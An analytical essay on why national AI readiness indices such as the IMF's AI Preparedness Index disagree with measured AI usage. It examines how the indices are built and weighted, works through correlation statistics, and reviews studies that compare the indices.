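# Why national AI readiness indices and observed AI usage disagree

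## What readiness and usage each measure

A national AI readiness index gives each country a single score that combines many indicators of conditions expected to favour AI adoption, such as broadband, schooling, research and law. Usage data record or estimate how many people in each country use AI tools, and how much they use them. If those conditions do favour adoption, the two measures should agree, and across the whole range of incomes they broadly do. *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024) reported that wealthier economies tend to be better equipped for AI, and *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between usage and GDP. Among countries of similar income, the agreement is much weaker.

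The United States is the best-known case of a country ranking higher on readiness than on usage. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores 174 economies from 0 to 1 in its AI Preparedness Index (AIPI), using data as of 2023. The United States scores 0.77, among the highest and close behind Singapore's 0.80 and Denmark's 0.78, according to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal. Microsoft's AI User Share uses device records to estimate the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI tools such as chatbots. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United States ranked 24th in the second half of 2025, at 28.3%, and 21st in early 2026, at 31.3%. It was still 21st in the second quarter, at 33%, according to Ifeng's *Microsoft report* (2026), a Chinese news item on the latest release. Denmark ranked 20th in the second half of 2025 and 22nd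 in early 2026. Singapore ranked second on usage, so it is high on both measures.

According to an article in GeekWire, a technology news site, the United States lay about 13 percentage points below the trend line on a chart of AI usage against income per head, the largest shortfall of any wealthy country. This looks odd because private investment in AI there reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than in the rest of the world combined, and Americans can open the same tools on the same day as anyone else, usually for free. The United States earns part of its readiness score by building AI, since research spending and patents enter the index. But the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, the note that documents it, focuses on preparedness to adopt AI rather than leadership in inventing it. A high score therefore amounts to an expectation about use, which can be checked against actual use.

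### Five things that go by the name of adoption

Before checking, one has to settle what "use" means, because writers on the subject apply the word "adoption" to at least five different things.

Readiness indices measure the conditions for using AI. A town with fast broadband, a good technical college and residents who pay their bills by phone has favourable conditions even if nobody there has ever used a chatbot. Which conditions matter is partly a guess. According to the IMF's own note, the institutional requirements for integrating AI across an economy are still uncertain.

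Penetration is the share of people who use AI at all. A bus driver who asks a chatbot for one recipe in three months counts as a user, and so does a student who consults one every evening. Microsoft's AI User Share measures penetration, since it counts anyone who has used a generative AI product during the reported period. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) incorrectly describes the metric as the number of people who use AI daily. Microsoft's own summary reports a rise in "intensity of use", but supports this with the number of economies where more than 30% of people are users, which is also based on penetration.

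Intensity is how much each user uses AI. One translator might check a single awkward sentence a week, while another runs every draft through a chatbot. Ranking countries by intensity can give the opposite order from ranking them by penetration, the share of people who use AI. Suppose that in one country 40 people in every 100 use AI and each asks two questions a week, while in another only 20 do but each asks ten. The first country has twice the penetration, but the second has two and a half times the use per head, with 200 questions a week per 100 people against 80. Intensity also varies among workers. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, points out that some firms build AI into their production while other people use it occasionally on their own initiative, and that in both cases the share of tasks done with AI can vary dramatically (EIG, 2026).

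Firm use is the share of businesses that use AI, such as a hotel chain that answers booking requests with a chatbot. This share can change greatly depending on whether one counts firms or their employees. Suppose one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not. Adoption is 10% if one counts firms and 91% if one counts the people who work at adopting firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

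Adoption figures depend as much on the question asked as on the unit counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff note, compares that 18% with two other results from late 2025. About 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and a survey of senior business leaders gave 78%, which the trade publication TechInformed describes as the share of the labour force at firms that have adopted AI. Both the 32% and the 78% figures give large employers more weight, so weighting cannot explain the gap between them. The explanations that TechInformed reports from the Fed include how the question was framed, how substantial a use had to be to count, what each respondent was in a position to know, and a possible wish to give an answer that sounds good. In an older version of the gap, 35% to 40% of workers but only 5% to 7% of firms reported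 using AI, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes most of that difference to measurement. Estimates of AI adoption in recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (2026). If figures for one country can differ this much, a comparison between two countries means little unless both figures come from the same question.

Advanced use means work with the most capable tools, especially agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. A developer who gives a coding agent a bug report and later reviews the finished repair is an advanced user. Microsoft counted 83,000 merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that a project has accepted) associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Penetration grew far more slowly, with the world's AI User Share rising from 15.1% to 17.8% over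 roughly the same months. Penetration and advanced use need not go together within a country either. Japan ranked 48th on penetration in early 2026, but its developers uploaded 129% more code changes than a year before, compared with a 78% increase worldwide. Those uploads include code that people wrote unaided, and their growth doesn't show the level of advanced use, so the Japanese figures only hint at a difference.

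### How to read the comparisons

A composite index averages measurements that start out in different units. In an invented example, countries X, Y and Z have 40, 30 and 20 broadband subscriptions per 100 people, and 20%, 50% and 30% of their adults have degrees. To put both indicators on one scale, the compiler subtracts the indicator's lowest value from each figure and divides by the difference between its highest and lowest values. Broadband becomes 1, 0.5 and 0, and degrees become 0, 1 and 0.33. The averages are 0.5 for X, 0.75 for Y and 0.17 for Z, so Y ranks first. If the compiler gives broadband three times the weight of degrees, X moves ahead with 0.75 against Y's 0.63, although nothing in either country has changed. The AIPI is an average of this kind, with equal weight on each of four groups of indicators.

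Researchers mostly use correlations to compare a readiness index with usage. A second set of invented countries shows what each statistic can fail to capture.

| Country | Income per head | Readiness score | People who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | 0.30 | 8% |
| B | $5,000 | 0.35 | 10% |
| C | $5,000 | 0.40 | 12% |
| D | $50,000 | 0.70 | 42% |
| E | $50,000 | 0.75 | 40% |
| F | $50,000 | 0.80 | 38% |

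Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely a plot of readiness against usage follows a straight line. Here it is 0.97, mostly because of the gap between the three poor countries and the three rich ones. Among D, E and F alone, the correlation is -1, with usage falling as readiness rises.

Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) compares only the order in which two measures place the countries. In the table it is 0.77, because D and F have swapped places. It suits questions about league tables, and a single extreme country distorts it less than it distorts Pearson's coefficient. The two coefficients are often close. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which estimates how much of each country's work machines could do, compared its score for physical tasks with the number of industrial robots in 19 countries and found a Pearson correlation of 0.476 and a rank correlation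 of 0.502. With so few countries, both estimates are imprecise. The usual 95% interval around the Pearson figure runs from about 0.03 to 0.76.

R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a statistical model accounts for. When the model fits a straight line to a single predictor, R² equals the square of the Pearson correlation, so in the table readiness accounts for 95% of the variation in usage. The robot comparison has a correlation of 0.476, which leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. A high R² does not show that readiness causes use. In the table, income alone would account for about as much of the variation in usage as readiness does.

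Income-adjusted correlation addresses that problem by correlating only the parts of readiness and usage that income does not predict. In the table, income predicts a readiness of 0.35 and a usage of 10% for every poor country, and 0.75 and 40% for every rich one. Countries C and F are both readier than their incomes predict, but C uses AI more than predicted and F uses it less. The two groups cancel out exactly, so the income-adjusted correlation is zero. For these six countries, the relevant correlation is therefore 0.97 for telling rich countries from poor ones and 0 for telling apart countries with equal incomes.

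If higher income pays for broadband and broadband leads people to use AI, adjusting for income also removes part of broadband's effect. An association of zero after adjustment is evidence that an index adds little information beyond income, but only weak evidence that the conditions it measures don't increase AI use.

The elasticity of AI use with respect to income is the percentage difference in use associated with a 1% difference in income. If countries with 10% higher income have 7% more AI use per head, the elasticity is about 0.7. An elasticity of 1 means that use rises in proportion to income, while a lower elasticity means that it rises more slowly. With an elasticity of 0.5, a country twice as rich as another would have about 41% more use. An elasticity estimated by comparing countries at one moment may not hold for one country as it grows richer.

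### Who relies on the figures

According to the IMF's note, users of the AIPI include policymakers, journalists, academics, think tanks and consulting firms. The index appeals to governments because it gives ministries a number to target and a list of things to improve. Melina says it helps identify the policies a country needs. In practice, much of the attention goes to rank. IndiaAI reported India's 72nd place along with the positions of Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and China, although the IMF advises against using the index for ranking, partly because several of its indicators are based on people's perceptions. People treat usage tables the same way. *UAE leads the world in generative AI use at 73.3%* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, credited the country's first place in Microsoft's latest estimates partly to government investment and digital infrastructure, but a ranking alone cannot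 establish that link.

Development banks use readiness scores to find countries worth learning from. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* describes a study that predicted each country's AIPI score from its economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated its output is. The study found 24 countries that scored well above the prediction, and Rwanda was the only low-income country among them. The United States was not on the list because its score was close to the prediction. The article concludes that governments should start with governance, since regulation and ethics most distinguished the 24. But that pillar makes up a quarter of the AIPI, so the study shows which component raises the score. It did not test whether people in Rwanda use AI more as a result.

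Forecasters want to know where AI will spread and who will gain from it. IMF economists Melina, Tavares and Wingender combine preparedness with access to the technology and AI exposure (the share of a country's work that current AI could speed up or take over) to examine how productivity gains will differ between rich and poor countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares an exposure score with observed use, using data on Anthropic's Claude for 114 countries, data on OpenAI's ChatGPT for 88, and Microsoft data for 106. A forecaster who adds a readiness score to such a model assumes that it helps predict future use even after accounting for income.

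Two questions need answers before anyone can rely on that assumption or on the advice governments draw from the scores. The first is how much readiness and usage disagree after separating differences between rich and poor countries from differences among countries with similar incomes. The second is which measure to trust when a ministry is deciding what to fix, a bank is deciding whom to copy, or a forecaster is predicting where people will use AI next.

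## How readiness indices are built

A readiness score reflects only the indicators its compilers include. The IMF introduced the AIPI in a 2024 staff paper on AI and the future of work, and its note lists every indicator, the institution that supplies it, and the calculation that combines them into one score.

### From 29 indicators to one score

The data come from eight institutions: the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union, the International Labour Organization, UNCTAD (the UN's trade and development body), the Universal Postal Union, the World Economic Forum and the Fraser Institute (a Canadian think tank that rates economic freedom). IMF staff sort the data into four dimensions.

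Digital infrastructure has ten indicators. Five are rates per 100 inhabitants: internet users, fixed telephone lines, mobile subscribers, and subscriptions to fixed and to wireless broadband. The rest are the cost of internet access relative to income, secure servers per million people, a postal reliability score, the share of people aged 15 and over who use a mobile phone for online transactions, and a rating of the government's online services.

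The human capital and labour market policies category has eleven indicators. Six concern education and skills: a composite of schooling and literacy, public spending on education, the quality of graduates' skills, digital skills among the working population, the share of graduates in science and engineering, and the share of those graduates who are women. The other five concern the labour market: how far individual firms set wages, how closely pay follows productivity, how easily workers move around the country, how well public programmes retrain them, and how much of the population has social protection.

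The innovation and economic integration category has six indicators: research spending, a measure of scientific papers and patents in frontier technologies, credit to the private sector, tariffs, other trade barriers, and the freedom of capital and people to cross borders. The regulation and ethics category has only two: how well the legal framework adapts to digital business models, and a combination of government effectiveness and "voice and accountability", the World Bank's term for citizens' say in choosing their government and their freedom of speech.

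The IMF scales each indicator with the formula used in the invented broadband example earlier, (x − min) / (max − min). Suppose internet users range from 10 to 100 per 100 inhabitants across countries. A country with 82 scores 0.80. If fixed telephone lines range from 0 to 60 per 100 inhabitants and the country has 15, it scores 0.25 on that indicator. Its digital infrastructure score is the plain average of ten indicators, so if the other eight average 0.60, it scores 0.585. If it also scores 0.55 for human capital, 0.50 for innovation and 0.70 for regulation, its AIPI is the average of the four dimensions, 0.58.

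An index has to reverse the scale for indicators where lower values are better. For example, the IMF scores the cost of internet access so that a higher score means cheaper access.

The formula uses the best and worst countries as its end points, so every score is relative. Suppose the lowest figure for broadband subscriptions is zero and the leading country goes from 40 to 50 per 100 people. A country that stays at 30 then drops from 0.75 to 0.60. A fall in a country's AIPI score between two editions would therefore not prove that anything there had got worse.

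### What carries the weight

The IMF gives its four dimensions equal weight and divides each dimension's weight equally among its indicators. Because the dimensions contain different numbers of indicators, individual indicators have very unequal weights in the overall index.

| Dimension | Indicators | Effective weight of each | Indicators from surveys of perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | 2.5% | 2 |
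| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | 2.3% | 5 |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | 4.2% | 1 |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | 12.5% | 2 |

These figures are based on counting each line of the IMF's list as one indicator. That gives 29, the same total that *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) reports for the AIPI. If government effectiveness and voice and accountability are counted separately, the regulation dimension has three indicators at 8.3% each, still about twice the weight of any indicator in the other dimensions.

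An indicator's effective weight is also the most it can add to a country's score. Raising internet use from the lowest level in the world to the highest would add 0.025, which is less than the 0.03 gap between the United States (0.77) and Singapore (0.80). The gap would close if respondents rated the adaptability of American law a quarter of the scale higher. Fixed telephone lines, which households in many countries are giving up, and postal reliability each have the same weight as internet use. The IMF reasons that dependable postal delivery supports e-commerce and requires good logistics, digital technology and skilled staff, all of which also help with AI.

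Ten of the 29 indicators come from what the IMF classes as surveys of perceptions. Together these ten carry about 45% of the index, because two of them make up the whole regulation dimension. Adding the indicator for the freedom of capital and people to move, which the IMF classes as expert judgement, brings the share based on opinion to almost exactly half. Six of the perception indicators come from the World Economic Forum and account for 24% of the score, nearly as much as all the infrastructure data. The IMF uses the latest year available for each indicator, and its links for five of those six lead to data for 2017 to 2019. If those are the years in the index, part of a score labelled 2023 reflects opinions from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

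An indicator's weight only caps its influence on the index. Its actual influence also depends on how much countries differ on it after scaling. If one small financial centre has twenty times as many secure servers per person as a typical rich country, the typical country and nearly all others score about 0.05. The indicator then raises the financial centre's score but barely separates the other countries, whatever its weight.

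Some of the indicators have little to do with whether people take up AI. The IMF includes retraining programmes and social protection because they help people through the disruption that AI may cause, but this is more about the consequences of adoption than its likelihood. It is also debatable which wage-setting system should score higher. The IMF gives a country a higher score when individual firms set pay, on the theory that competitive wages speed adoption, but it acknowledges that central bargaining could help workers retrain in their existing jobs. The voice and accountability indicator can lower the score of a country without free elections, even if its residents are keen to use chatbots.

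Only one AIPI indicator, the measure of papers and patents, mentions AI in its description, and it concerns research. The indicators closest to measuring AI use are the share of people who make transactions by phone, internet use, and digital skills. These probably make a person more likely to try a chatbot. A country's AI use could triple in a year without changing its score if nothing else changed.

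### Whether the weights are to blame

An IMF check using principal component analysis makes it harder to believe that the odd weights explain why the AIPI orders rich countries so differently from usage data. The method finds the weighted sum of a set of indicators that varies most across countries. If broadband, schooling and online government services rise together from poor countries to rich ones, the method weights all three heavily. An indicator that varies independently of the rest, as spending on education relative to GDP might, gets little weight. The weights come from the data, so nobody has to decide how much telephone lines should count.

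IMF staff calculated this weighted sum for each dimension, scaled the four results from 0 to 1 and added them. They describe the result as equivalent to simple averaging. We would expect this if most indicators within a dimension follow the same underlying pattern, with national income the obvious candidate. Halving the weight of telephone lines matters little if countries with many lines also have plenty of broadband and good online services. Removing the postal score would probably also change the AIPI little.

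The IMF's check added the four scaled results, which kept the dimensions equally weighted, so it did not test the decision to let two regulation indicators count as much as eleven on labour and education. Principal component analysis also can't show much about how to weight those two indicators against each other, because it always gives equal weights to two positively correlated indicators with the same spread. The note gives no figures for how closely the two versions of the index matched. They could match almost perfectly across 174 economies even if Denmark and the United States, which are 0.01 apart, changed places.

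Principal component analysis derives weights from how the indicators relate to one another, without using data on who uses AI. Agreement between the two versions shows that the AIPI is a stable summary of its 29 indicators, but not whether they are the right indicators. Reweighting cannot add information that none of them contains.

The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries. It notes that no internationally accepted statistical standard exists for such an index and that this one is unlikely to capture every relevant aspect. It suggests that governments use the scores as an indication of where they could improve. A gap of 0.01 between two scores corresponds to 8% of the scale on a single regulation indicator, which supports the advice against ranking.

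The IMF has also not updated the index to a later year. The latest revision in its note, from December 2024, withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Taiwan, Uzbekistan and Afghanistan, because each had less than 25% of the indicators for at least one dimension. A country needs only three of the ten indicators to pass the threshold for infrastructure. If the IMF averages whatever indicators are available, as the rule suggests, a country with one regulation indicator could have a quarter of its AIPI determined by one survey result.

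### An index of governments

Several other organisations publish indices that journalists and ministries quote alongside the AIPI. They differ a good deal in scope.

| Index | Latest edition | Countries | Indicators | Main groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index | data as of 2023 | 174 | 29 | 4 |
| Government AI Readiness Index | 2025 | 195 | 69 | 6 |
| Global AI Index | 2025 | 93 | 108 | 3 |
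| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | 2025, with data to 2024 | 36 | 23 | 7 |

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, has published eight editions of the Government AI Readiness Index. Until 2024, the index focused on how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators grouped into three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. According to *Data Critique*, a project page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, Oxford Insights used unweighted averages at every level, much as the IMF does.

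For the 2025 edition, the company changed the question to "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" In the report on that edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) argue that public services are only one route to that benefit, because governments also buy AI, promote it in sectors such as health and education, and limit its harms. The six new pillars, divided into 14 dimensions, are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion (the AI industry and its workforce), and resilience (how well a government manages AI's social, economic and security risks).

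Iida and colleagues call their framework normative, meaning that it sets out what a government ought to attend to. It is poorly suited to predicting how many residents use a chatbot, and they don't present it as a way to do so. The difference between these two purposes is clearest in the policy capacity scores, where Egypt and Serbia get the full 100, Switzerland 39 and Japan 70. Iida and colleagues attribute Nigeria's 80.5 to growing investment in its AI sector, detailed policy documents and a stated intention to collaborate internationally. On AI infrastructure, Nigeria scores 39 and Japan 71.

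The public sector adoption pillar comes closest to measuring use. It covers whether government policy encourages trials of AI and whether agencies scale up what works, and it relies on e-government as evidence. Estonia scores 99.6 on it and the United Arab Emirates 97.3. A country whose ministries process tax returns with AI can score well even if few of its people have tried the technology themselves.

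Iida and colleagues publish every country's six pillar scores, so readers can test other weightings. The published ranks don't match a plain average of the six. Denmark ranks 11th and the Netherlands fourth, though Denmark's average is higher. China ranks eighth, though its average is nearly three points below Denmark's. These ranks are possible only if the AI infrastructure pillar, the development and diffusion pillar, or both count for more than some of the others. The table below compares the published ranks with those from weighting all six pillars equally and those from leaving out these two.

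| Country | Published rank | Six pillars weighted equally | Without AI infrastructure and development and diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Germany | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Singapore | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| China | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Denmark | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Estonia | 21 | 14 | 3 |

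Reweighting can move a country a long way within the leading group. Estonia gains 18 places without the two pillars on which it scores lowest, and China loses 13. The United States' rank is much less sensitive to the weights, because it ranks first on infrastructure and development, sixth on public sector adoption, joint ninth on policy capacity and ninth on resilience. It ranks 27th on governance, but only a weighting dominated by that pillar would bring it near the 21st place it held in Microsoft's usage estimates for early 2026. The choice of weights therefore does little to explain the gap between American readiness and usage, at least within this index.

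Changes in method also make it risky to compare the index's ranks across years. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to eighth in 2025, but the two editions used different questions and indicators. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of Chinese strength, and they suspect that China should rank higher still, because outsiders have little access to data on what its government and companies deploy. But readers can't separate China's progress from the effect of the new framework using the published ranks alone. Oxford Insights also issued a corrected report in January 2026, because the December 2025 version contained incorrect scores and rankings.

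### Indices of AI industries

The Global AI Index began at Tortoise Media, a British news company, and now appears under the name of *The Observer*, the newspaper that Tortoise bought. It ranks countries by AI capability, using three pillars called implementation, innovation and investment. According to Taiwan News, it uses 108 indicators from 24 public and private sources. The United States, China and Singapore lead the 2025 edition, the sixth, and the United Kingdom is fourth.

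The Implementation pillar covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment for AI, rather than the use of AI, as its name might suggest. The Innovation pillar covers research and development. Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place* describes the evidence for innovation as research publications and open-source activity, and the evidence for investment as government spending plans and private money going into AI companies. None of the seven subpillars measures how many people or firms use AI, so a country with active laboratories and a large venture capital industry will score well whether or not its accountants and nurses use chatbots.

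According to Fattorini and colleagues, the Global AI Index ranks countries both in absolute terms and relative to their size. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*, a company's summary of the results, attributes Singapore's third place partly to its "intensity", meaning AI activity relative to the country's size, not how much each user uses AI. The AIPI relies mainly on rates, percentages and ratings, so a small country can match a large one on almost every indicator. The main exception is its indicator of papers and patents, which the IMF describes as a count.

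Outsiders would struggle to recalculate the Global AI Index with different weights. Fattorini and colleagues compare it with the AIPI, the Government AI Readiness Index and their own tool, and mark only their own as built on publicly available data. They have an interest in their tool comparing well, but they do document their weights more fully than the other three indices do.

Stanford University's AI Index project built the Global AI Vibrancy Tool to measure "AI vibrancy", defined as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies in a country. The project argues that some measures used in other indices, such as internet access and science graduates, describe a country's general technological and educational base and may not capture its progress in AI. Nearly all of the tool's indicators are therefore specific to AI. The 2024 version had 42 indicators in eight pillars.

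To set the weights, four senior members of the team each rated every pillar and indicator from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median rating. Research and development received 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. The other four pillars received 2 or less. Research and development therefore makes up 29% of the total weight, and the economy 23%. The team thought education and responsible AI were important but gave each only 2, because the data covered some countries much better than others. Three indicators with poor coverage received a weight of zero, so they appear in the tool but don't affect the ranking.

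Multiplying each indicator's share by its pillar's share gives the effective weights, some of which also look strange. The heaviest indicators, at 4.6% each, are exports of semiconductor parts and the computing power of a country's supercomputers. Having a national AI strategy and the number of AI laws passed count for 4.4% each. The number of notable AI models a country's organisations have built counts for only 3.7%, because it shares a pillar with ten other weighted indicators. Since a strategy either exists or doesn't, a government can raise its country's score more by publishing one than its industry could by going from no notable models to the most in the world.

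The tool scales its indicators as the IMF does, though from 0 to 100, so one country with an extreme value can compress the scores of the rest. American companies attracted $67.22 billion of private AI investment in 2023 and Chinese companies $7.76 billion, the second-highest total. If the lowest country received next to nothing, the United States scores 100 on that indicator and China about 12. Every other country scores below China, so the indicator separates the United States from everyone else but is little help in comparing, say, Germany with Japan.

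When a country lacks a figure, Fattorini and colleagues fill in the median of the other countries, which gives it a middling score on something nobody has measured there. They usually require 70% data coverage, but their tool includes six countries that fell short, among them Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Estonia, because of their strategic importance. They advise caution with those countries' results.

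Users can choose between absolute and per-capita figures, and this choice changes the ranking more than any plausible change in weights would. On absolute figures for 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21 and Singapore, in tenth place, 18.15. On per-capita figures, Luxembourg led with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Absolute figures suit an investor looking for the largest AI industry, but per-capita figures are more relevant to predicting what share of residents use AI, since a big country's many laboratories don't make each resident more likely to use a chatbot.

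Even the absolute ranking mixes totals with rates. A third of the weight in its economy pillar falls on rates, such as the concentration of AI workers among a country's LinkedIn members and the net migration of people with AI skills. This helps explain how Luxembourg scored 26.25 on the tool's economic sub-index, within a point of China's 27.09, even though that sub-index uses totals for investment.

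Further down the table, small changes in method can reorder countries. The United Kingdom and Singapore are seven ranks but only nine points apart, less than a third of the gap between the United States and China. Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes to the weights can shift countries in the middle and lower tiers considerably, and their own revision of the tool has since confirmed this. The 2025 release cut the number of indicators used for scoring from 42 to 23, a set that *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes as streamlined. It also merged education, workforce and diversity into one talent pillar, according to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*.

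In the original version, India ranked fourth for 2023 and the United Kingdom third. The new release puts India seventh and the United Kingdom sixth for the same year, a drop of three places each, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China*. Indian coverage presented India's subsequent move from seventh to third as a leap, but compared with its original rank of fourth, India rose one place. Another update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so these ranks may change again.

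None of the 42 indicators in the 2024 version records how many people or firms use AI. The closest are AI skills listed on LinkedIn, job advertisements that ask for such skills, and the volume and tone of social media posts about AI. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the percentage of businesses that use AI but decided against it because the available surveys covered too few countries. They also wanted to include public opinion surveys, but pollsters didn't repeat them every year and kept changing the questions. They say the economy pillar's weight of 8 signals a need for more indicators of AI adoption.

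The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) groups the AIPI, the Government AI Readiness Index and Stanford's ranking under "AI development & adoption". "AI development" fits the Stanford tool well, but adoption is what the AIPI's compilers hope the conditions they measure will lead to.

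## How far the indices agree with one another

How ready a country appears to be for AI depends heavily on which of at least seven indices is used. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) tries to measure how much the choice matters. Its comparison includes the AIPI, the Government AI Readiness Index, the Global AI Index and Stanford's Vibrancy Tool. It also includes the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital technology in general; the AGILE Index, which scores 40 countries on how they govern AI; and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which looks at human rights.

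Levy Yeyati calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores in each pair of indices, using the countries that appear in both. The ten pairs among the first five indices averaged 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33, so the eleven new pairs averaged only about 0.2.

He writes these figures as percentages and concludes that the rankings "often disagree as much as they agree". A correlation of 0.47 means that one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other (0.47 squared), not that the two agree 47% of the time. The correlations also vary widely between pairs, and few are close to the average.

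| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index and AIPI | 0.93 |
| Global AI Index and Stanford | 0.88 |
| AGILE Index and AIPI | 0.72 |
| AGILE Index and Government AI Readiness Index | 0.50 |
| AIPI and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Global AI Index and OECD | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | -0.44 |

### Institutions and industries

Indices of institutions and general digital conditions agree with each other, and so do indices of AI research and business. Most of the disagreement is between these two groups, and it persists in their component scores. The AIPI and the Government AI Readiness Index correlate at 0.92 on infrastructure, 0.85 on governance and 0.78 on human capital. The Global AI Index and Stanford's tool correlate at 0.86 on research and development. But Stanford's research score and the AIPI's innovation score, both meant to reflect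 a country's capacity to innovate, correlate at 0.02.

Levy Yeyati attributes the disagreement between the indices to different ideas of readiness. Country size probably matters at least as much. The AIPI mostly adjusts for size, while Stanford's default ranking and much of the Global AI Index depend on totals. The ranks he collected for four countries fit this explanation.

| Index | Countries covered | China | India | Estonia | United States |
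|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index | 83 | 2 | 10 | 32 | 1 |
| Stanford | 36 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1 |
| Government AI Readiness Index | 183 | 23 | 45 | 21 | 1 |
| AIPI | 174 | 29 | 65 | 5 | 3 |
| OECD Going Digital | 44 | 11 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| AGILE Index | 40 | 1 | 34 | not covered | 2 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 138 | 32 | 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Gap between best and worst rank | | 31 | 61 | 30 | 4 |

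India and China get their best ranks from indices that give weight to national totals, while Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, does best on the others. These differences in rank are only a rough guide to how much the indices disagree, because the lists differ in length. For example, 32nd place puts Estonia near the bottom of Stanford's table but in the upper half of the Global AI Index.

The United States ranks in the top five of all seven indices, so its high readiness is not a quirk of the IMF's method. Switching to another index would not explain why Americans use AI less than expected from the country's AIPI score.

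### How far to trust the correlations

Levy Yeyati's paper contains several errors. It ranks the United States 17th in Stanford's index, although the country has the highest score and the paper's own gap of 4 requires it to be first. The notes to a chart comparing Latin America with the rest of the world count 364 "countries" for the Government AI Readiness Index and 308 for the AIPI, far more than exist. For several indices the count is almost exactly double the true one, and the notes mention repeated entries for the OECD data, so the spreadsheet probably lists many countries twice. Duplicating every row exactly would leave a correlation unchanged but make it look more certain than it is. It is unclear whether the correlations used the same rows.

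Small samples are a more serious problem. Any comparison with Stanford's tool covers at most 36 countries, and any comparison with the OECD's at most 44. Even with every country included, the usual 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.32 between Stanford and the AIPI runs from about zero to 0.59. For the Global AI Index and the OECD, it runs from about -0.25 to 0.34. Levy Yeyati describes that last pair as "essentially random", which is possible, but so is a modest relationship.

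The samples also differ. The 0.93 correlation between the AIPI and the Government AI Readiness Index covers countries from the poorest to the richest, so much of it may reflect income, as in the invented example of countries A to F. Stanford's 36 countries are a selected group with a narrower range, so the correlation between any two indices would tend to be lower there. The 0.88 correlation between Stanford's index and the Global AI Index is distorted by an extreme value, because both give the United States about twice China's score. A rank correlation would have been distorted less, but Levy Yeyati used scores throughout.

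He also mixed data from different years. The AIPI covers 2023, the Global AI Index and Stanford's tool are 2024 editions, and the OECD and AGILE data come from 2025. He dates his Government AI Readiness data to 2023, but China's 23rd place comes from the 2024 edition. Oxford Insights has since replaced that edition's framework, so the 0.93 may no longer hold.

The average correlation of 0.33 across all seven indices deserves the least confidence. Levy Yeyati finds that the Global Index on Responsible AI barely correlates with the others, but in his appendix its governance component correlates at 0.78 with the AIPI's regulation score and at 0.79 with the governance score from Oxford Insights. It is hard to see how the totals could be almost unrelated when these components match so closely. The division into two families is better supported, because it appears in the components as well as the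 totals.

### Investing for the index

Levy Yeyati's most serious criticism is that governments "invest for the index". He argues that they publish strategies, chase patents and set up showcase institutions to raise their scores, and neglect less visible work that would help residents more.

The Policy Capacity pillar of the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index covers what governments plan and promise. Egypt, Serbia, the United Kingdom and Australia all score 100 on it, but Egypt scores 48 on AI infrastructure and the United Kingdom 72, while Serbia scores 36 on the development and diffusion of AI and Australia 63. Countries as different as the United States, Canada, Chile, China and Denmark share a policy score of 92.5, which suggests that the compilers add up a fairly short list of graded items. Egypt released a new edition of its AI strategy in early 2025. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks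 first in Africa for government AI readiness* treated its perfect score as significant because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had invested heavily in policy and still scored lower.

So a government can reach the top of this pillar without much of an AI industry, but not the top of the overall index. Egypt ranks 52nd overall, and Switzerland, with only 39 points for policy capacity, ranks 26th.

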